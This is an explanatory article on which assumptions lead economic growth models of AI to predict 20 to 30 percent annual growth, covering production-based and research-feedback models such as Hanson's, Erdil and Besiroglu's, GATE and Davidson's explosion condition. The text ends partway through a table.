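# Which assumptions make AI growth models predict 20 to 30 percent annual growth

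## How growth models represent AI, and what counts as explosive growth

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the goods and services that an economy produces, after inflation. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization whose staff wrote some of the early studies of AI and growth. Economists explain figures like this with growth models, which are short systems of equations that describe how output depends on workers, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology, and how those inputs change over time. Some economists use these models to study what happens to growth if AI takes over much or all of the work that people now do.

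Predictions of economic growth with AI vary widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect predictions from people close to the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts 30 percent or more in his essay "Situational Awareness", and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. A single model can produce much of this range. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) run one model through three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive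 work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

### Doubling times and the 20 to 30 percent threshold

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The difference between 2 and 30 percent is larger than it looks, because growth compounds:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
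| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

Open Philanthropy uses electrification to illustrate a tenfold speed-up. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

The figure of 20 to 30 percent began as a definition. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wanted a test for "transformative AI", meaning software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. As she explained to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, her test was whether growth becomes ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told the Future of Life Institute that she chose the factor of ten because growth rose from roughly 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1 percent after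 it. Ten times today's 2 to 3 percent is 20 to 30 percent. Her colleague Tom Davidson used the top of that range in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 percent a year.

The threshold is a round number based on a historical analogy rather than the result of a model. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, gives reason to doubt that analogy. Output per person in Britain grew by an average of only about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652, but growth varied widely from year to year. Single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common just before the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer now. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration relative to normal year-to-year variation, and by that measure a comparable acceleration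 today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 percent. This is a good reason not to treat the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for 30 percent growth. It is a weaker objection to the models, because their growth rates come from assumptions about machines and research and could reach 30 percent even if growth had never accelerated in the past.

Studies that weigh AI growth against catastrophic risk, such as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), take a growth rate of this kind as an input. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), assumes 10 percent a year and calls that "extraordinarily rapid".

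### High growth and singularities

Economists also use "explosive" in a stronger sense, for growth that feeds on itself until output becomes infinite at a definite date, usually called a finite-time singularity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive when feedback loops overcome diminishing returns, and their simulation ends in a singularity within six years. Reserving "explosive" for growth of about 30 percent or more a year is safer, because a model can reach that rate without a singularity.

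Growth can be very fast without accelerating. If each machine in a factory builds 0.3 copies of itself a year, net of wear, and the design never improves, the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year forever, and output stays finite at every date. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe this case, in which machines replace labor entirely and technology does not improve.

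Growth on a path to a singularity must eventually pass 30 percent a year, but it can also stay well below that for generations. Suppose the growth rate equals 2 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. Growth is then an ordinary 2 percent a century before the singularity, 20 percent ten years before, and 200 percent one year before.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish a "Type I" explosion, where the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any moment, from a "Type II" explosion, or finite-time singularity, where output becomes infinite within a finite time.

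Singularities in fitted curves have a poor record as forecasts. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday) and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The day has passed with no sign of a singularity. Davidson describes a similar curve, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, that reaches infinity by 2047. The equations below make it easier to see what went wrong with the population curve.

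### How tasks produce output

Most models of AI and growth treat production as a set of tasks, such as driving a truck or reading an X-ray. People do some of them and capital does the rest. To automate a task, in these models, is to make it possible for a unit of capital to do what a unit of labor did before. Aghion and colleagues build on the simplest version, which the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. It leads to the Cobb-Douglas production function:

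Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. The exponent α is both the weight of the tasks that capital does and the share of income that capital owners receive. Automation raises α.

Suppose that making clothes takes two equally important tasks, cutting and sewing, and that machines cut while people sew. Then α is one half, and output is the square root of cutting times sewing. If machines cut 100 times as much cloth while sewing stays the same, output rises tenfold. If they cut 10,000 times as much, it rises a hundredfold. The returns to cutting diminish, but output has no upper limit. If machines take over the sewing as well, α becomes 1 and output depends on capital alone.

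A tenfold rise in clothing from the same amount of sewing is hard to believe, which is why many models use a more flexible form, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two equally weighted tasks X₁ and X₂ it is:

Y = A [½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas, and the same hundredfold improvement in cutting raises output tenfold. At σ = 0.5, it raises output by a factor of only 1.98, and even unlimited cutting could at most double output because sewing would limit production. At σ = 2, the improvement would raise output about thirtyfold, and most of that gain would remain even if nobody sewed. The gain therefore depends on σ, which nobody observes directly.

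When σ is below 1 every task is essential, and the ones that improve slowly are the weak links of the economy. Aghion and colleagues treat this as the natural case. With many equally weighted tasks, of which machines do a fraction f, their function becomes:

Y = A [f^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The terms in f arise because the economy spreads its capital over the automated tasks and its workers over the others, so each automated task gets K/f units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−f) units of labor. Automating another task spreads capital more thinly but leaves more labor for each remaining task. Each time the human share of tasks halves, the labor available for each one doubles. With σ below 1 and plenty of capital, most of the gain from automation comes from this concentration of labor. Once capital per automated task no longer exceeds labor per human task, further automation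 brings no gain until the capital stock grows.

### Ideas and the returns to research

Technology also needs an equation of its own. The standard one makes the yearly addition to A depend on research and on how much people have already discovered:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (research input)^λ

The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below 1, since they duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for others to finish. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is (research input)^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth of research input must equal β times the growth of A. In the long run, then,

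growth of A = r × growth of research input, where r = λ/β.

The returns to research, r, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research input rises by 1 percent. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third for the whole economy. If r is 0.32 and research input grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. The model explains where ideas come from, but steady growth requires an ever larger research effort, and that increase needs a source. A one-time doubling of research input speeds up progress temporarily. Growth then falls back to 1.3 percent, with technology ending up about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If research input stopped growing, growth would fade, halving in 25 years if λ equals 1. Davidson finds this pattern in the past 80 years, when the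 number of researchers grew exponentially while output per person in the leading economies grew at a steady pace.

At r = 0.32, the equation implies that technology can grow by 20 percent a year indefinitely only if research input grows by more than 60 percent a year indefinitely. No human workforce can sustain that growth, and much of the argument over AI and growth is about whether a workforce of computers could.

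### Capital, people and the feedback loop

Capital grows when people invest part of output instead of consuming it, and it shrinks through wear:

dK/dt = sY − δK

The reinvestment rate s is the share of output that goes into new capital, and δ is the share of the capital stock that wears out each year. If s is 25 percent, yearly output is a third of the capital stock, and δ is 5 percent, capital grows by 3.3 percent a year. If capital then doubles while the workers and technology stay the same, output rises by only 26 percent when α is one third. Investment then barely covers the wear on the larger stock, and capital growth drops to about 0.3 percent. Open Philanthropy illustrates this with laptops. The first billion extra laptops make many workers more productive, but once there are ten billion, another billion hardly matter because each one needs a person to use it.

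Reinvestment still amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and the capital raises output again. In the Cobb-Douglas model the rounds add up to a simple formula, in which output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by (1 − α). With technology growing by 1.28 percent a year and α at one third, that gives 1.9 percent, close to the actual record of the United States since 1870. Raise α to one half and growth becomes 2.6 percent. Raise it to 0.9 and growth is 12.8 percent, with no change in research at all. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and growth depends on how fast machines can reproduce.)

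Aghion and colleagues raise an objection to this version. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so growth and the capital share should have risen throughout, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Either σ is below 1, so that the work left to people keeps its share of the economy, or new tasks for people have appeared about as fast as machines took over the old ones. Neither explanation settles what would happen if machines could do every task, including new ones.

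Labor is the only input that does not yet have an equation. For most of history, its growth depended on output. More ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Open Philanthropy illustrates this loop with invented numbers. If every hundred new ideas double the population, a small population might take 3,000 years to have its first hundred ideas, the doubled population 1,000 years to have the next hundred, and the population after that 300 years. Growth speeds up even though no one becomes cleverer. Von Foerster's curve reflects this process. Around 1880, however, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output then raised incomes instead of population, so the loop broke and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate.

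It is uncertain how much of the earlier acceleration the loop explains. As evidence for the loop, Open Philanthropy cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had developed in isolation. The regions with larger populations in 10,000 BCE had more advanced technology in 1500, with no exceptions. But five regions is a small sample, and figures for output before modern times are largely guesswork. Many economists prefer to explain the acceleration by a one-off change in production methods around the Industrial Revolution. If they are right, there is less reason to expect AI to repeat it.

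The case that machines could restore the loop depends less on ancient history. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that labor is probably the only key input that cannot easily expand along with the economy. A country that doubles its output can double its stock of machines, but it cannot double its adult population the same way. If AI does the work, the country can buy more AI capital, meaning the chips, data centers and robots that automated work runs on. More output then pays for more workers again, and these artificial workers can produce goods, ideas or both.

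With the feedback loop restored, growth rises for a time and then levels off if each round yields less than the one before, but the model heads toward a singularity if each round yields more. The inequality that separates these outcomes is the model's explosion condition, which depends on both r and the weight of automated tasks.

Whether a model predicts annual growth of a few percent or 30 percent depends mostly on the values modelers choose for a handful of quantities. One is r, which determines how much technology improves when research effort increases. Another is s, together with the output that a unit of capital yields once machines do all the work. The automated share f and the elasticity σ have to be considered together, because 95 percent automation raises growth much more when the last 5 percent is dispensable than when it is essential. The last is the speed of the transition,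 which the long-run formulas don't specify. An economy heading for 30 percent growth might take five years to reach it or fifty, depending on how quickly machines learn the remaining tasks and how quickly people can build the AI capital to run them.

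## The case from production: growth is fast once machines can build machines

In the simplest case, growth can be fast even if AI does not speed up invention, as long as machines do all the work, including making more machines. The workforce can then grow as fast as the stock of factories. Trammell and Korinek compared models of automated production with models of automated research. They found that automating production alone would sharply raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

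### Growth when machines do all the work

Once machines do every task, labor drops out of the production function and output is proportional to the capital stock:

Y = BK

Here B is output per unit of capital, meaning a year's output divided by the value of all the machines, chips and buildings that produce it. Replacing Y with BK in the earlier equation for capital, dK/dt = sY − δK, and dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate:

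g = sB − δ

Output is always B times capital, so it grows at the same constant rate.

The formula does not guarantee fast growth. Suppose the economy reinvests 20 percent of its output, a year's output is worth 40 percent of the capital stock (B = 0.4), and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percent a year, about as fast as the world economy grows now with billions of human workers. To reach 30 percent with the same reinvestment and wear, B would have to be 1.75, which means the machines would have to produce almost twice their own value every year.

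People who expect fast growth think B could get that high because today's capital mostly can't replace a worker. A worker in a rich country earns tens of thousands of dollars a year. A $15,000 machine that did the same job would pay for itself within months, and its owner could spend the proceeds on more machines.

The figure of $15,000 comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computing operations per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At 2023 prices, a dollar of AI hardware and electricity bought about 2 × 10^18 operations. Software as efficient as the brain would therefore need about $15,000 of computing to replace one worker. They put this cost, c, into a Cobb-Douglas model of the United States in which AI workers have a weight of 0.7 and ordinary capital 0.3. Technology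 never improves. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At $15,000 per AI worker, the economy has to reinvest at least 20 percent of output, which is within the normal range for Western countries. This figure excludes wear. If chips and other capital wore out at 30 percent a year, the required rate would double to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. Long delays between investing and getting the machines lower growth only slightly in the model.

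Rearranging their condition gives B = 0.3 × ($150,000 / c)^0.7, where c is the cost of an AI worker. B is 1.5 if an AI worker costs $15,000 and 0.4 if one costs $100,000. So the low-growth example above, with 3 percent growth under full automation, assumes that AI workers are expensive.

Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000. The economy would then have to reinvest all of its output to grow by 30 percent, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. But they expect the price to fall. The cost of AI hardware had been halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

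The $15,000 covers only computing, while an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed such a robot, B would be about 0.36 and growth about 2 percent. Many jobs need no robot, and robots would probably get cheaper as factories made more of them, but the case for 30 percent growth from production alone requires both physical and cognitive labor to be cheap.

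Companies could have good reasons to automate everything well before automation could deliver explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages will eventually make it profitable to replace workers even if robots never get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an American economy with $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers. In that economy, a machine that could do any job would be worth building at a price of almost $1 million, ignoring wear and running costs. But an economy run entirely by machines at that price would produce only about 8 percent of the value of its capital each year. Reinvesting a fifth of that output would not cover wear of 5 percent a year.

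### Other routes to fast growth, and one objection

The rapidly growing workforce is one of three arguments that Erdil and Besiroglu make. Another, which they consider relatively strong, is the feedback loop described earlier, in which AI workers also do research and growth accelerates.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if people keep some of the work. Suppose machines take over 90 percent of tasks and do them in practically unlimited quantities, while people concentrate on the other 10 percent. If σ is 0.5, output ends up 100 times higher. This gain happens only once, but growth would average 58 percent a year if it took ten years, and a little under 10 percent if it took 50. The argument is weakest in assuming unlimited quantities. If AI supplied only nine times as much labor as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, and Erdil and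 Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-level workers. They regard this argument as less robust than the other two.

A good objection to the whole approach is that AI workers would add output without adding customers. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same goods. With AI workers, the same number of people would each need to consume far more or far better things. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth significantly harder if AI can't also speed up research. They reply that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

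Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they warn against high confidence in that estimate. By their account, Davidson's earlier estimate was 30 percent, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving. They also consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, which they think is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments would want AI for both money and military power, they argue, so controlling it would be more like controlling nuclear weapons than regulating nuclear power stations. They add that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out.

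### Hanson's model: growth follows the price of computers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) derives a growth rate of 45 percent a year from more cautious assumptions about production. In his model, doubling every input less than doubles output, so machines that copied themselves would not be enough to keep growth high. Growth continues because technology improves, at rates Hanson fixes in advance. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year.

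At first computers are too expensive to replace people. They have a weight of 2 percent in production, labor has 25 percent and other capital has 50 percent, and world output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once machines are cheap enough to do any job, labor's weight passes to computers, which then have 27 percent. The growth rate becomes

g = (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.50 − 0.27) = 45%

where 34.7 percent is the continuous rate at which computer prices fall when they halve every two years. Output then doubles every 18 months. Erdil and Besiroglu summarize the result as growth rising to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40 percent a year.

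Almost all of this growth comes from cheaper computers. If their price stopped falling, the same formula would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3 percent, which is no faster than before automation. If the price halved every four years instead of every two, growth would be about 25 percent. Hanson's result therefore requires computers to keep improving at their old, very fast pace after they have become the main workforce, but it doesn't require invention to speed up.

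Hanson also considers an economy in which people still want some services from other people. If labor keeps a weight of 5 percent, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, so growth is still about 31 percent a year. The model assumes that machines appear instantly and never wear out, which makes the transition faster but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

Hanson argued that such a rate was not absurd by citing his own extrapolation of historical growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. That date has passed without any such change. This is evidence against the extrapolation but not against the model, which describes what happens once machines can do most jobs and doesn't predict when they will be able to.

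### Land, human services and the road to full automation

Machines also need land, energy and minerals, which factories can't copy. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed natural resource to a Cobb-Douglas model in which machines do all the work. Returns to capital then diminish again, and in the long run output grows at the growth rate of technology divided by the resource's share of income, which is currently below 5 percent. If the share is 5 percent and TFP grows by 1.28 percent a year, as in the earlier example based on American history, output grows by about 26 percent a year (1.28% / 0.05) instead of 1.9 percent.

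If natural resources are essential in the stricter sense, with σ below 1, their scarcity would eventually hold back output however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to happen in the foreseeable future. Sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth as humanity uses, and rare-earth metals are widespread in the crust at low concentrations, so getting more of them mostly requires energy.

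Machines might be able to build other machines before they can replace nurses or waiters. In that case capital could still grow at sB − δ, because producing more of it would require no labor. If consumer services combine capital and labor in Cobb-Douglas form, with a weight of one third on capital, 30 percent growth in capital produces 10 percent growth in consumption. But if people are essential to those services, consumption cannot keep up with capital. Trammell and Korinek treat the Cobb-Douglas version as a special case rather than a likely outcome.

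Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition to full automation by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. In their business-as-usual scenario there is no hardest task, so people always have some work left, and growth stays close to that of the past century. In the two AGI scenarios there is a hardest task, because the human brain has finite computing power. Machines can do it after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after five in the aggressive one. Both dates are assumptions based on a 2023 statement by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years.

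After full automation the economy follows Y = BK, with households choosing how much to save. The long-run growth rate is

g = (B − δ − θ) / η

where θ measures how impatient households are and η how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives long-run growth of 18 percent a year for the baseline scenario. The number of years until full automation does not appear in the formula, so with everything else equal, getting there in five years instead of 20 brings fast growth forward without making it any faster in the end.

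The 18 percent also depends on how much households choose to save. With B at 0.4 and wear at 5 percent, as in the example that gave 3 percent growth, an economy would have to reinvest 57.5 percent of its output to grow by 18 percent. Households in this kind of model may well choose to save that much because the return on investment is so high, but no modern economy reinvests that much.

Capital also limits how much automation can raise output during the transition. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has as much capital as labor, and full automation only doubles output. With ten times as much capital as labor, it raises output elevenfold. If automation outpaces investment by enough, there are too few machines to do every task they could do, so people do some of those tasks too. An extra machine then adds as much output as an extra worker, and the economy behaves like Y = BK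 even though some tasks still require people. With ten units of capital per unit of labor, this begins when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. It ends once investment catches up, unless automation continues.

### How the GATE model turns investment into workers

The models discussed so far take the price or the arrival date of artificial workers as given. The research group Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*; Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) to calculate both.

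GATE starts in 2025 with a world economy of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and $200 billion a year of investment in AI computing. An imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research, aiming to make consumption as valuable as possible over the long run. Hardware research makes new chips cheaper, while better software gets more out of every chip, including old ones. Effective compute is the available computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

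Several things slow this process down. About 30 percent of the computing stock wears out every year. Building new capacity quickly is very expensive, because chip factories take around two years to build and their supply chains are hard to expand. Progress in chips and algorithms also slows as they approach their maximum efficiencies.

The planner uses some effective compute to train better AI, which raises the share of tasks that machines can do. This share starts at 10 percent, when the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 operations. With the default settings, it begins to rise at around 10^30.5 effective operations and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in that range adds about 15 percentage points. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's estimate based on the human brain and evolution, and *GATE* lets users set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The planner can also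 partly make up for less training by running a model longer on a hard task.

The rest of the effective compute runs the trained systems as "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing assigned to it divided by the computing needed to match one person. Matching one person takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At GATE's starting price of a dollar for 10^18 operations per year, a digital worker for the hardest task would need $1 million of hardware. That is far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000, so GATE's high growth rates do not come from assuming that such workers are cheap at the start.

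People and digital workers do tasks that combine with an elasticity of substitution σ of about 0.6, so every task is essential. Together the tasks form a labor input with a weight of 0.65 in production, and ordinary capital has the other 0.35. There is little direct evidence about tasks, so the value of σ comes from studies of how well capital substitutes for labor in the American economy. Total factor productivity stays constant, so growth comes from more workers and more capital. As machines take over the last tasks, the model approaches Y = BK.

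### What GATE predicts

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and exceeds 30 percent a year when it has automated between 50 and 70 percent. They had expected explosive growth from a model like this, but not so long before full automation. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another usually did not prevent a large acceleration.

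The speed of automation explains much of this. Suppose AI goes from doing 10 percent of tasks to doing 30 percent, digital workers are abundant, and people move to the tasks that remain. GATE's equations then raise the total labor input by as much as 89 percent. If ordinary capital keeps up, output rises by the same proportion. That is growth of about 24 percent a year if the change takes three years, but only about 3 percent a year if it takes 20. A figure like "20 percent growth at 30 percent automation" therefore describes an economy that is automating very quickly.

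Automation is fast in GATE because the model's planner invests so much in AI. In the default simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that can do their work even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal.

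Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also admit that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and that they can't fully explain the difference. Investment in 2025 is one of the few GATE predictions we can already check, and the model's figure was about 50 times the whole Stargate commitment. I think this counts more against the model's timing than against the investors.

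The authors do not believe the timing either. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible". They intended GATE to show broad patterns rather than make precise forecasts, and they added three optional features to see whether more realistic assumptions would tame it:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. The simulation reduces the perceived value of research spending by a factor of ten.
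- Investors don't know how far automation can go. They give a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI cannot move to other tasks. This is deliberately pessimistic, and it makes the remaining human tasks a tighter constraint.

With all three features switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around the point of full automation. Undervaluing research barely changes initial investment in AI, and adding uncertainty lowers it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. The 12 percent growth therefore comes from a simulation in which people invest far more in AI than they actually do.

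Critics who think GATE is too optimistic point out that it omits robotics and the time businesses need to adopt new technology. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, so a digital worker needs only computing, even to lay bricks. It also ignores market power, though a company that dominated AI might prefer to sell less of it at a higher price. The *GATE* paper names further limits, including a shortage of training data. It also cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Better software could partly compensate, but full automation in the default settings requires 10^36.5 effective operations.

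Other critics think GATE's assumptions are too conservative. AI in the model can't improve technology outside computing, so TFP never grows, and growth levels off after full automation instead of continuing to accelerate. GATE leaves out TFP growth partly because it can send output toward infinity, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve. The model also can't represent AI that rapidly improves its own software while the wider economy grows at a normal pace.

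Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is a mistake to be confident either way about whether growth will exceed 30 percent a year by the end of the century. They give probabilities below 1 percent and above 99 percent as examples of overconfidence.

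## The case from research: growth accelerates when AI produces new ideas

The GATE model holds technology outside computing constant, so its growth levels off once machines do every task. If technology improves too, growth keeps rising. Davidson shows this with a model from the economist William Nordhaus, in which steady progress makes every machine more productive, raising output per unit of capital, B, each year. In the earlier example, a fully automated economy reinvests 20 percent of its output and grows by 3 percent a year. If its technology also improves by 1.28 percent a year, growth rises without limit, but it takes about 110 years to reach 30 percent, and output never becomes infinite.

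Growth could rise much sooner if AI also did the research. A larger economy would pay for more AI systems to do research, and their discoveries would make the economy even larger.

### When every input can grow with output

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, and so is technology if output pays for research. Labor has not been accumulable in rich countries since about 1880, but AI workers would make it accumulable again.

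Together these inputs have increasing returns. A country that doubles its factories and workers can double its output by building everything a second time. It doesn't need twice as many designs, because any number of factories can use the same one. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples. But new ideas become harder to find, so growth accelerates only if the increasing returns are strong enough to overcome that difficulty.

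Davidson works out the balance in a model based on the one by Aghion and colleagues, with land and other natural resources added. Capital and labor both contribute to production and to research. Growth rises without bound if

(weight of capital in research) / (1 − weight of capital in production) > 1/r

Davidson takes r to be one third, so the left side has to exceed 3. Capital receives about 40 percent of income today, which puts the left side at 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The economy would pass the threshold if capital's weight rose above 75 percent in both production and research. If AI replaced all workers and natural resources kept a weight of 10 percent, the left side would be 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, three times the threshold.

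In this model, replacing people only in research would not be enough if production still depended on them. The condition would then be r > 1, and an r of one third is far below that. This fits the earlier result from Trammell and Korinek.

Growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find, not because families became smaller. If so, AI workers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson tested this in several models by replacing a generous estimate of the returns to research, based on the past 10,000 years, with a much lower one from the 20th century. Growth still accelerated whenever labor could grow with output, but not otherwise. However, these models all assume that population and ideas reinforce each other, so the test shows only that the explanation is consistent, not that it is true.

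The same theory predicts a slowdown if AI does not replace workers, because population growth is falling. Davidson cites one projection in which output per person grows by an average of only 0.45 percent a year until 2100.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent, based on a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-third chance that it then leads to explosive growth. Economists in a survey he cites were far more skeptical. All of them gave a 90 percent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. However, the survey showed them growth figures only for the 20th century and did not mention the possibility of advanced AI.

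### From one self-improving technology to a network

An r of one third is an average for the whole economy, but software and computer chips have improved much faster than most other things. In a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (No. 35155), Davidson and colleagues therefore give each technology its own returns to research and let each one speed up research on the others.

The simplest case is software that improves itself. AI labor, the amount of work AI can do, depends on how much computing is available and how efficiently the software uses it. If the stock of chips is fixed, software that is 1 percent more efficient supplies 1 percent more AI labor. If AI also does all software research, the extra labor eventually improves the software by another r_S percent, where r_S is the returns to software research. When r_S is 0.5, the successive gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 percent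 and so on, and progress fades. When r_S is 1.2, they are 1, 1.2, 1.44 percent and so on, and progress accelerates.

If AI does only some of the research, the loop is weaker. Let f_S be the share of the software research tasks people used to do that AI now does. When σ is 1, 1 percent more AI labor raises research input by f_S percent and software by f_S × r_S percent. Even if r_S is 1.2, automating half the tasks gives a loop strength of only 0.6, so progress fades.

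Research on hardware also increases AI labor, because it raises the amount of computing that a dollar buys. An extra 1 percent of AI labor improves software by f_S × r_S percent and hardware by f_H × r_H percent, and both gains increase AI labor again, which then improves both technologies further. The strength of the combined feedback is therefore the sum of these two products. If each is 0.6, neither technology can sustain an acceleration alone, but their sum of 1.2 is enough to sustain one.

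The last step is to let the economy buy more chips as it grows. If people spend a constant share of output on chips, 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more AI labor. AI can raise output in two ways:

- It can produce goods and services. Let f_Y be the share of workers' tasks in production that AI does. Labor has a weight of 1 − α in production, so 1 percent more AI labor directly raises output by (1 − α) × f_Y percent. Reinvestment in ordinary capital then multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α), as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas formula. The two factors cancel, leaving f_Y percent.
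- It can do research on general technology, meaning everything outside software and computer hardware. If it does a share f_A of that research, 1 percent more AI labor raises TFP by f_A × r_A percent. Reinvestment multiplies this gain by 1/(1 − α) as well.

Adding everything up gives the explosion condition:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A / (1 − α) > 1

The left side is the further percentage increase in AI labor that eventually results from a 1 percent increase. If it is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last, and the model heads toward a finite-time singularity. If it is below 1, each round is smaller, and growth settles at a constant rate that depends on how fast the human workforce grows. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues express the condition for explosive growth in money terms, as a requirement that a dollar spent on running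 AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

### Why the threshold is 13 percent

The paper sets labor's share of income, 1 − α, at 0.6. It takes r_S to be about 1, r_H to be 5 and r_A to be 0.32, based on historical records of research effort and progress. The terms of the condition are then:

| What AI labor does | Share of tasks automated | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Produces goods and services | f_Y | 1 |
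| Improves software | f_S | 1 |
| Improves hardware | f_H | 5 |
| Improves general technology | f_A | 0.32 / 0.6 = 0.53 |

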